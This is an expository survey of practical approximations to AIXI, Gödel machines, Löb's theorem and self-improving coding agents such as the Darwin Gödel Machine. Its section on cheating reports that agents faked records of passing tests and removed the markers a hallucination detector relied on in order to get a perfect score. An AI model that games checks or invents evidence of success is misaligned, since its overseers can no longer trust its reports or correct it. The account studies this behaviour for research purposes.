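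### AIXItl: trying every short program

Hutter described AIXItl in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his chapter in the Goertzel and Pennachin collection. He first considered limiting AIXI's hypotheses about the world to programs of at most *l* bits that need at most *t* steps. But he could show only that this agent does better than agents that plan by brute force, which is a weak guarantee because a brute-force chess program plays very poorly in a reasonable amount of time.

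AIXItl instead searches through programs that choose actions, which may use any method at all. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. A bad program could output an enormous estimate, so AIXItl considers only programs for which there is a proof that the estimates are never too high. It works like this:

1. Before acting, go through every string of *l_P* bits and check whether it is a proof of this kind. If so, keep the program it concerns, provided that the program has at most *l* bits.
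2. In each cycle, run all these programs for up to *t* steps each.
3. Perform the action of the program with the highest estimate, then pass the environment's response to all of them.

Hutter proved that no program within these limits can justify a higher estimate than the one AIXItl acts on. The costs are of the order of

time per cycle = 2^l · t

time to set up = l_P² · 2^(l_P)

Suppose that *l* is 100 bits, about as much as 12 letters of text, and *t* is 1,000 steps. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could need 40 million years to choose one action. At 400 bits, the number of programs to try exceeds 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the universe has performed. The setup takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*,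 an earlier statement of the theory, describes a slowdown by a factor of 2^l as what one can "realistically hope" for.

AIXItl also has weaknesses that faster hardware would not fix. It never uses a program that acts well but has no short proof that its estimates are sound. It may also switch programs mid-task, and some good programs may be unable to continue what another has started.

Hutter separated an agent's need for experience from its need for computation, and AIXI economizes only on experience. His example is a message encrypted with a public key. A short program can recover the original message by finding the key's prime factors, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn how to decrypt such messages. Finding the factors, however, takes an impractical amount of time. Hutter considered this separation one of the insights that made an elegant theory possible. He thought he had reduced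 AI to "(mere) computational questions", but Wang objects that these questions make up most of the subject.

### Prediction trees in place of all programs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) keeps the structure of the AIXI equation but replaces the two parts that no computer can carry out. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with small tree-shaped models instead of all possible programs, and plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining every one.

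The agent converts its actions, observations and rewards into bits. A prediction tree estimates the probability of the next bit from the most recent ones. The simplest tree uses a single probability regardless of the earlier bits. A slightly larger one uses one probability after a 0 and another after a 1.

Trees learn these probabilities by counting. If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a particular context, the estimated probability that the next bit is a 1 is

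(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

After three 1s and no 0s, this is 3.5/4, or 7/8.

Suppose these two trees start with equal weights and the data are 0101010, with the first 0 serving only as context. The simplest tree assigns the next six bits a probability of 5/1,024, because it counts three 1s and three 0s and ignores their order. The larger tree uses the previous bit to predict the next one. Since 1 always follows 0 and 0 always follows 1, it assigns the same six bits a probability of 100/1,024. Its weight is now 20 times that of the simplest tree. It gives the next bit a 7/8 chance of being a 1, while the simplest tree gives 1/2, so the weighted average is 6/7.

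This is Solomonoff's method with a much smaller set of hypotheses. It also favors simpler trees, halving a tree's initial weight for every bit needed to describe its shape. But there are 458,330 possible shapes even for trees that use at most the last five bits, and MC-AIXI-CTW used as many as 96. Veness and colleagues avoided evaluating each tree separately by using context tree weighting (CTW), an existing prediction method. Large trees contain smaller ones, so CTW can store the shared parts once and compute the exact weighted average over all the trees. The computation for each new bit grows only in proportion to the maximum number of past bits the trees use.

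In the version of CTW adapted for agents, the trees take actions into account without predicting them. This version also uses a separate set of trees for each bit of the environment's response, so that a bit describing a wall, for example, is not confused with a bit of the reward.

### A sample of futures in place of all of them

The agent plans with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked well in programs for the board game Go. Before each action, it simulates several hundred possible futures, using the prediction trees to generate the environment's responses. Each simulation follows paths that earlier ones have explored until it reaches a new situation. It adds this situation to the search tree, completes the future with random actions, and uses the total reward to update the average reward for each action along the path. When time runs out, the agent performs the action with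 the highest average.

The simulations should concentrate on promising actions without neglecting the others. At each situation in the search tree, they therefore choose the action with the highest value of

average reward + C · √(ln T / Tₐ)

Here the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *T* is the number of visits to the situation, *Tₐ* is the number of times the simulations have tried the action there, and *C* controls how much the simulations explore. Suppose *C* is 1 and there have been 100 visits. One action has an average of 0.6 after 80 trials, and another has an average of 0.5 after 20. Their values are 0.84 and 0.98, so the next simulation tries the second action, whose value is higher because it has had fewer trials.

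Sampling greatly reduces the work of searching. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man, each cycle has 4 possible actions and the game's response takes 24 bits. A full search only four cycles ahead would have to consider 2¹⁰⁴ histories (about 2 × 10³¹), whereas MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 500 futures.

Such a short planning horizon limited the agent's exploration. AIXI explores whenever information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, but an agent that plans four cycles ahead cannot account for a benefit that arrives in the fifth. Veness and colleagues therefore had to add random actions. In Pac-Man, the agent began by acting almost entirely at random, and after 100,000 cycles it still chose about 37% of its actions that way.

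### What the agent learned to do

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and Pac-Man. After a learning period, they turned off random exploration and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles:

| Problem | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | Find a goal among four cells without seeing its position | 5,000 | 0.50 |
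| Cheese maze | Find cheese, seeing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door that hides gold | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen while seated and stand before opening | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Find a corner without seeing its position | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Play against random moves | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent's habit | 10,000 | 0.25 |
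| Kuhn poker | Play poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The rewards differ from problem to problem, so the scores are not comparable. Veness and colleagues considered all the scores optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, for example, the best possible average reward against the opponent they used is 1/18 per round, or about 0.056.

In the Tiger problem, the agent had to discover what listening does and how reliable it is, without being told. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which gives the correct location 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. If the agent listens twice and hears the same answer, the chance that the answer is correct rises to about 97%, and the expected reward from opening the door is about 6.7.

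To measure how much the search contributed, Veness and colleagues replaced it with a simpler planner that tried each possible first action and followed it with random ones. The score fell from 3.97 to −0.97 in Extended Tiger, but was equal or only slightly lower on the other problems. They attributed these small differences to their "modest set of test domains", where learning a good model mattered more than planning.

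Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learners. Active-LZ predicts with a method related to Lempel–Ziv compression, and U-Tree divides its past experience into states that predict different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every problem where all three were compared. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not handle tic-tac-toe, because it had to go through every possible observation in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote their own and tuned it separately for each problem to make the comparison fair.

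Pac-Man was far harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent moved through a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts and received only 16 bits of information per cycle. These covered adjacent walls, ghosts and food in a direct line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost caught it. It gained 10 for each food pellet and 100 for eating them all.

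The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It improved with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Each cycle takes 26 bits, including the action, so 96 bits of context cover less than four past cycles. The agent also planned only four cycles ahead, so in an empty corridor it may have had no information favoring either direction.

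### How much generality survived

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version of the agent, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This is right in one respect, since the same program accepts any problem expressible as actions, observations and rewards. But the program's range of hypotheses is much narrower than AIXI's.

A very short program can generate a sequence in which the gap between 1s keeps growing (1, 0, 1, 00, 1, 000, 1 and so on), so AIXI's predictor would soon learn it. But once the gaps are longer than 96 zeros, the 96 bits before every 1 are all zeros. A tree that uses only the previous 96 bits therefore cannot predict when the next 1 will come, however much data it gets.

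Veness and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. If the trees have to be large, the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience, and they thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. Their theoretical guarantee is limited to environments that depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles, follow rules that never change, and allow an agent to recover from any mistake. They argued that the average reward in these environments approaches the best possible, but said the argument was not completely rigorous.

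Hutter was less cautious in his 2012 survey, where he called the agent a "practical breakthrough" that was "finally muting earlier critique that UAI [universal AI] is only a theory". He stressed that the same agent had learned several games without any knowledge of the domain. It did start without the rules, but the experimenters built in some knowledge of each problem by choosing how far back the agent looked and how far ahead it planned. It looked back 42 bits and planned two cycles ahead in Kuhn poker, compared with 96 bits and 12 cycles in the 4 × 4 grid.

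Later work on this line has been mostly theoretical. Veness and colleagues had the agent learn to predict its own search decisions and used these predictions instead of random actions in its simulations, which improved its performance in the cheese maze. Genewein and colleagues cite results from 2023 and 2026 that go further, showing that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They also mention versions of AIXI with Schmidhuber's speed prior, which are still impractical. They cite the 2011 paper as an example of a more sophisticated approximation.

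### Random programs as an intelligence test

Like AIXI, the Legg–Hutter measure cannot be computed, but researchers can estimate it by sampling. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, using them as environments, and weighting an agent's score in each by the program's length. Legg and Veness turned this into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

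A tester who chooses each bit of a program by tossing a coin draws programs with the same probabilities as Solomonoff's weights. The tester can therefore simply average the agent's total rewards over a sample of *N* programs:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V(π, pᵢ)

Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a language with eight instructions in which almost any string of symbols is a valid program. They added a ninth instruction that produces a random symbol. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's action and writes a reward followed by an observation. One of the simplest environments writes the action back twice, first as the reward and then as the observation, so the agent has to learn to choose the highest-numbered action.

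Random programs often run forever, so Legg and Veness allowed 1,000 steps per cycle and discarded any program that exceeded the limit. About 90% finished in time. They also removed pointless code, such as an instruction to add 1 followed by one to subtract 1. They ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acted at random would score about zero. To compare two versions of an agent, they tested both on the same programs so that neither could score higher just by drawing easier programs.

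They scored a random agent and several learning agents in trials of different lengths. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, which shows that the test gives sensible results for simple agents whose relative ability was already fairly clear. This result is weaker evidence that the test could correctly rank two unfamiliar designs.

The sampling leaves out every environment that needs more than 1,000 steps to respond and, in practice, complicated ones too. A program 60 bits longer than another is about 10¹⁸ times less likely to be sampled. Nearly all the sampled environments are therefore small abstract puzzles, and an agent could score well without being able to recognize an object or follow a conversation.

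The choice of programming language also matters, as it does for the original measure. Legg and Veness pointed out that a language like Lisp, which handles lists concisely, would make problems about lists more common, while one like Prolog would favor logical rules. They thought a test of practical ability should ideally use a language that resembled the real world, with three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that common real situations had short programs. But such a language would be much harder to develop, and its designers would have to choose which features of the world to include. Builders had faced similar choices when deciding whether to use making coffee or attending preschool as a test.

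### A recipe or a limit

A builder can read this record as a failure to get beyond toy problems. The agent needed five million cycles of experience to master a three-card game. The methods that made it practical, CTW and Monte Carlo tree search, came from outside the theory of AIXI, and the agent's designers had to add exploration by hand. Hutter conceded in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a practical system should have special-purpose algorithms from the start to save computation, and he disagreed with builders only about whether intelligence was complicated in theory.

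A formalist can answer that Veness and colleagues knew from the ideal which parts to look for and how to fit them together. They needed a predictor that averages over many hypotheses and favors simple ones, and a planner that takes account of what the agent will learn later. They could also see exactly what they had given up, because their equation differs from AIXI's mainly in the set of hypotheses. This is an advantage over designs whose limits become apparent only in use. The builders' systems did not move beyond toy problems either, since the published tests of NARS involve cart-poles, small grids and simple video games.

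Genewein and colleagues' comparison with thermodynamics suggests how much an ideal can help engineers. An engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvins and releases it at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/900, or two-thirds, of that heat into work. Engineers cannot design pistons and valves from this formula, but they can use it to calculate how far an engine falls short of the limit and to see that a hotter source would raise it. AIXI similarly suggests that better prediction and deeper planning should help. But nobody can calculate AIXI's score, so engineers cannot use it to measure how far a real system falls short. Veness and colleagues could tell that their agent played Kuhn poker almost perfectly only because the game had already been solved.

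Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, are much more modest than Hutter was in 2012. They write that "deriving practical algorithms that scale remains elusive" and that the theory has not been the main influence on modern AI. They also note that giving brute-force search more computing power fails on almost every problem beyond toy ones, including chess. They attribute progress to better starting assumptions, rules of thumb that narrow the search, and learned estimates that avoid the need to follow every line to the end. The AIXI equation contains none of these shortcuts, because an agent with unlimited computing power would not need them.

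## Self-improving programs: proof or testing

AIXItl is slow partly because it cannot replace the search method Hutter gave it. A program that could rewrite any part of its own code might find a faster method, but a bad change might also ruin it. Schmidhuber wanted the program to prove that a change was worthwhile before making it. More recent systems make the change in a copy, test the copy and keep it if it works.

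### How a Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that starts with two parts. A solver works on the machine's task using any ordinary learning method, and a proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself. The two share the computer's time over the machine's single life of many steps.

The searcher begins with ordinary mathematics, including probability theory, and with axioms about:

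- the hardware, such as a rule that the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere
- the initial program, including the searcher (this is not circular, since a program can print its own text)
- the rewards for particular inputs and the costs of computing and acting
- whatever the designer assumes about the environment
- the utility function, which assigns a value to the machine's future, such as its expected total reward

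The search then works like this:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. They can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or record the present contents of part of the memory as a fact. They have no way to add an invalid step.
2. Such a program also writes a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
3. A checking routine looks at the last theorem in the proof. It must state that switching to the rewrite at a certain time *t* has a higher utility than continuing to run the present program.
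4. If so, and if time *t* has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The required theorem has the form

u(switch at time t) > u(keep searching at time t)

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine lives for 1,000,000 steps and completes one task every 100 steps. At step 100,000 it finds a rewrite that needs 50 steps per task, and installing any rewrite takes 1,000 steps. If it kept searching, at step 200,000 it would find another rewrite that needs 20 steps per task.

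If the first rewrite deletes the searcher, a machine that switches completes 899,000/50, or 17,980, more tasks. A machine that waits completes 1,000 tasks before step 200,000 and 39,950 after it, so the machine should wait. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, the machine can install both rewrites. It then completes 1,980 tasks before step 200,000 and the same 39,950 afterward, so it should switch. A program that accepted any immediate gain would make the wrong choice in the first case.

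### What the optimality theorem says

Schmidhuber's theorem applies if the utility function can be formally stated and the axioms are consistent. Every rewrite the machine makes is then "globally optimal", meaning that making it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

This follows almost directly from the rule for accepting a rewrite, much as AIXI's optimality follows from its definition. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the result will be the best possible program. Its only comparison is between each rewrite and what the present searcher would otherwise go on to do. Consistent axioms are also not enough for a machine in the real world, because they can still misdescribe its surroundings.

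The theorem rules out one obvious failure, in which the machine adopts a new utility function merely because it promises enormous rewards. The machine judges every change by its present utility function. It can also improve the parts that Hutter left fixed in AIXItl. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine uses AIXItl as its solver in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. A short proof might show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's long setup and start pressing the lever.

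### The cost of proof and the problem of axioms

The searcher tries all proof-writing programs in parallel and gives longer ones less time. Suppose its language has 8 instructions, so each additional instruction makes a program 8 times less probable. If the right program has 10 instructions and takes 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search needs up to about 2 × 10¹² steps. At a billion steps a second, a computer could finish in 37 minutes, but it could need 75,000 years if the program has 20 instructions.

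Schmidhuber expected the machine to shorten such searches by speeding up its own searcher, but it has to find the first speedup with the original searcher. He ended his paper with the open practical question of which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

The designer must also describe the environment. The description may specify only that the world follows some unknown computable probability distribution, but the less it specifies, the harder it is to prove that any particular change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a program that uses a language model to write software. The tool seems likely to help, but one designed for a different setup may confuse the model. Whether it helps depends on the model's training and the task, and nobody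 has axioms from which to derive the answer.

Some useful changes may be impossible to prove useful, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Schmidhuber replied that if nobody can prove a change useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people often adopt a change after trying it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A machine that has rewritten itself may do so again. Schmidhuber argued that this needs no special treatment, because the proof for the first rewrite must already cover the effects of all later ones. But a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such proofs hard to obtain.

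Suppose the new version will also make a change only after proving that the change is useful. The present machine usually can't predict which changes the new version will make, so it needs a general argument that any change the new version proves useful really is useful. If both versions use the same axioms, the machine has to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

Löb's theorem concerns any formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S itself. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

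1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Add to T the assumption that S is false.
2. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove S.
3. T does not prove S exactly when the enlarged system is consistent. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. The assumption that S is false leads to a contradiction, so T proves S.

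Let S be the statement that a certain rewrite is useful. If T could show, for every rewrite, that a proof of usefulness guarantees usefulness, then T would prove every rewrite useful, including one that erases the machine. A sound T therefore cannot show this guarantee for every rewrite.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed it in 2013 for agents that build successors like themselves. One way around it is to give the successor weaker axioms. A machine with an extra axiom stating that T is reliable can trust a successor that uses T. But the successor lacks that axiom, so its own successor must use weaker axioms still. A machine that starts with ten such axioms can produce only ten generations this way.

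The obstacle does not block every rewrite, and the rewrites that avoid it most easily are those that end self-improvement. For example, a machine can prove that switching to a program that only presses a lever forever is worthwhile without trusting any later proofs, because the new program contains no proof searcher. Schmidhuber noted that a Gödel machine may delete its proof searcher in some "uninteresting environments".

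Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would pass their properties on to their successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Adding probability theory to a Gödel machine's axioms does not by itself solve the problem, because the machine must still find a logical proof before it acts.

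### An attempt to build one

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Steunebrink and Schmidhuber took up the practical problem of implementing a Gödel machine. They continued the work in their chapter in the 2012 AGI collection. Steunebrink described their progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was collaborating on the project.

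He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and the list of functions it is executing. This is difficult because a program changes its own state by inspecting it. Sleight divides the computation into very small blocks and lets the program pause between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million opportunities a second to examine itself. A program could disable itself but could not crash Sleight.

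Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a formal description of Sleight's rules that a program running on Sleight could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself. He also listed Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He did not mention any rewrite that the system had proved useful.

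Steunebrink said he was hedging his bets by also working on AERA, the builders' system that grows from a small seed program. He doubted that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and just wait, and thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat like children, testing and correcting them along the way. Schmidhuber also co-wrote *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the 2013 paper on AERA.

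Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had used testing instead of proof. In the 1990s, his success-story algorithm let a program modify the way it learned, and undid any modification that was not followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. He reported that this solved a complex task in which the program had information about only part of its surroundings. He preferred proof in theory because some behaviors take a lifetime to evaluate, and a machine with one life would reach the end of it by the time it had tested such a behavior.

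### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues returned to testing, but used a large language model to propose and write the changes. Their Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run software. They tested the agent on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of mostly shorter programming problems in several languages.

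The first agent had only two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, which contains every working agent so far.
2. Give OpenAI's model o1 the parent's code and a record of a task it failed, and ask for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change in a copy of its own code.
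4. Test the copy on programming tasks, starting with 10 and adding more if it does well.
5. Add the copy to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The choice of parent is random, with weights that favor agents with high scores and few working offspring. For an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, the weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

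An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later one 50.0%. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the figures were 14.0% and 38.0%. The system had developed ways to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. It had also begun to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

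The Polyglot result also shows how choosing a winner by its test score can exaggerate progress. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on the whole collection, it scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. The initial agent had scored almost the same on the 50 tasks used to choose the winner, so harder tasks probably don't explain the best agent's lower score on the whole collection. More likely, the best agent was partly lucky on those 50 tasks. The gain was still large, but it was about 17 percentage points rather than 24.

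Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method missing:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the greatest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that followed. The third row shows a test of whether agents that are better at programming are also better at improving agents. The result suggests that they are, but on SWE-bench, having the original agent make every change still produced 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%. The full system cost about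 $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with $10,000 for the third or fifth version.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the first agent 19.0%. The same evolved agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although it had evolved without Polyglot tasks. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, beating the first agent by little more than one percentage point when two Claude models replaced o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalization too, but the small margin suggests that much of the Polyglot gain came from correcting weaknesses of o3-mini.

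The model that proposed changes had access to the official tests for the failed task, so its changes might have included answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The gains on tasks from the other collection are better evidence that the agents had not just memorized solutions.

### Cheating on the test

The system sometimes produced false evidence of success. In one case, the language model wrote a convincing record of tests it had never run, showing that they had all passed. This record became part of the model's input, so it later proceeded as if its code worked. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, describes this in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* as the system hacking its reward function. That description is somewhat misleading, because the invented record could mislead the agent about its own work, but the official tests still determined its score.

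In a second case, which fits the description better, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from reporting tool use that had not happened. They put a marker in the record whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool without using it. An agent could score up to 2 points.

One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers used for detection, which the instructions prohibited changing. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught this case because the archive preserves every change for people to inspect.

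A proof requirement would not necessarily have prevented this, because a Gödel machine's proofs concern the utility function as written, which may differ from what the designer intended. If that function penalized the markers that the detector found, the machine might prove that removing them increased its utility.

### Later systems

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a high score on programming tasks indicates that an agent is good at improving itself. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine weakens this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its search measures how productive an agent's clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that solves 30% of its tasks but has descendants that solve 50% may then be a better parent than one that solves 40% and has only weak descendants. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which evaluates a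 rewrite by everything that follows from it.

The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task rather than in a separate phase. Other work lets systems modify more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not modify its language models, its archive or its method of choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another project led by Jenny Zhang, lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that the system's performance improved in several domains.

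This moves toward Schmidhuber's original aim, since his theorem depends on having no unmodifiable software. Zhang and colleagues, however, suggested in 2025 that it might be safer to keep a part that the system cannot change and that can stop the rest. Such a part can protect a test from the program being tested, whereas in a system that relies on proof it could only block changes already known to be good.

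### What testing gave up

No Gödel machine appears to have proved and carried out a useful rewrite of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced large, measurable gains in about two weeks, but passing its tests guarantees little about how it will behave in other situations. For example, a flaw that causes harm in one task out of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in 200 tests. Small improvements are also hard to detect. For an agent that solves about 40% of its tasks, a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance variation. A proof could establish either a tiny improvement or the absence of a rare flaw, if its axioms were true.

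Testing suited this problem because failures did little harm and wasted little time. Each new agent was a copy in an isolated environment, the tasks were short, and the system could discard any agent that no longer worked. Nearly half of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could not edit code properly. Schmidhuber's argument for proof applies better to a machine that has to change itself while in use and cannot undo a mistake. Such a machine would gain the most from a guarantee, but it usually acts in a world too complicated to axiomatize.

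Self-improvement worked this well in the new system partly because a language model could read an agent's failures and suggest a sensible repair. The model supplied programming knowledge that was missing from both the archive and the rules for choosing parents. Replacing proof with testing was not enough on its own, since Schmidhuber had already tried testing in the 1990s. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* likewise says that a feasible version of the Gödel machine remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived.

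## Which approach led to today's large models

The language models that made the Darwin Gödel Machine possible are neural networks with billions of adjustable weights, trained to predict the next piece of text. Formalists can claim some credit for these models, because Legg co-founded DeepMind and Hutter's theory had long treated prediction and intelligence as closely related. But researchers outside both schools did most of the work, by building larger networks and measuring how much performance improved.

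### Legg and Hassabis at DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer, at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco about the future of AI. Legg talked about universal measures of intelligence, the subject of his work with Hutter. Hassabis argued that researchers should work out which algorithms the brain uses and combine these with machine learning, rather than ignore the brain or copy it neuron by neuron.

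DeepMind's first famous program, presented in 2013 and described more fully in 2015, combined these interests. It learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. In the 2015 tests, DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, a modest version of Legg's idea that intelligence means doing well in many environments. The program stored past moments of play and trained on them again in random order, which the team compared to the way the brain's hippocampus replays recent experience. It used a form of Q-learning, and its network came from mainstream deep learning.

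Joel Veness and David Silver, who had helped build MC-AIXI-CTW, the small working approximation of AIXI, also worked on the Atari program. That program did not use MC-AIXI-CTW's prediction trees or simulated futures. The formalists' contribution of people and an aim is therefore easier to see than any contribution of algorithms.

Schmidhuber's record is similar. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM, a network that can hold information over long sequences, and it became a standard tool for processing language. They developed it by studying why ordinary networks failed to learn across long gaps, and the theory of universal prediction made no obvious contribution.

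DeepMind also did not create the first large language models. Other researchers at Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, introduced the transformer in 2017 as a network for translation, and OpenAI enlarged it to make its GPT models. If Legg's career is evidence for the formalists, it is also weak evidence for the builders, because he once worked for Goertzel.

### Prediction as compression

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter said he saw no difference between compression, understanding and prediction. In his view, understanding data means finding a short program that produces it.

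The link between prediction and compression is exact. A method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It gives every possible file its own segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the probability the predictor assigns to the file, and records the file as a number inside that segment. If a predictor gives the three letters of a short file probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole file has a probability of 1/64, and picking out a segment of that length takes about six bits. With a better predictor that gave each letter a probability of 1/2, the file would take only about three bits. The recipient runs the same predictor to turn the number back into the file.

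Engineers train language models to reduce log-loss, which is this same number of bits. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

Hutter tried to use this link well before large language models existed. In 2006 he launched the Hutter Prize, which offered €50,000 for better compression of the first 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, in the hope that better compressors would be steps towards AGI. He later increased the prize money tenfold and the amount of text to one gigabyte.

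In 2023, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, published *Language Modeling Is Compression*. They took finished models that had learned only from text and, without training them further, used them to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small image patches and recorded speech. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this experiment along with several of their own. These are some of the compressed sizes, as percentages of the original:

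| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The largest version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The small transformer had also learned from text and compressed it well, but it more than doubled the size of the image and speech files. Something about the larger models let them pick up patterns in data unlike their training data.

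The comparison has two weaknesses. Delétang and colleagues cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes to fit the models' input, which disadvantages gzip because it normally looks for repetitions over longer stretches. FLAC, an audio format, also compressed images slightly better than PNG did, so a good score on an unfamiliar kind of data does not by itself indicate intelligence.

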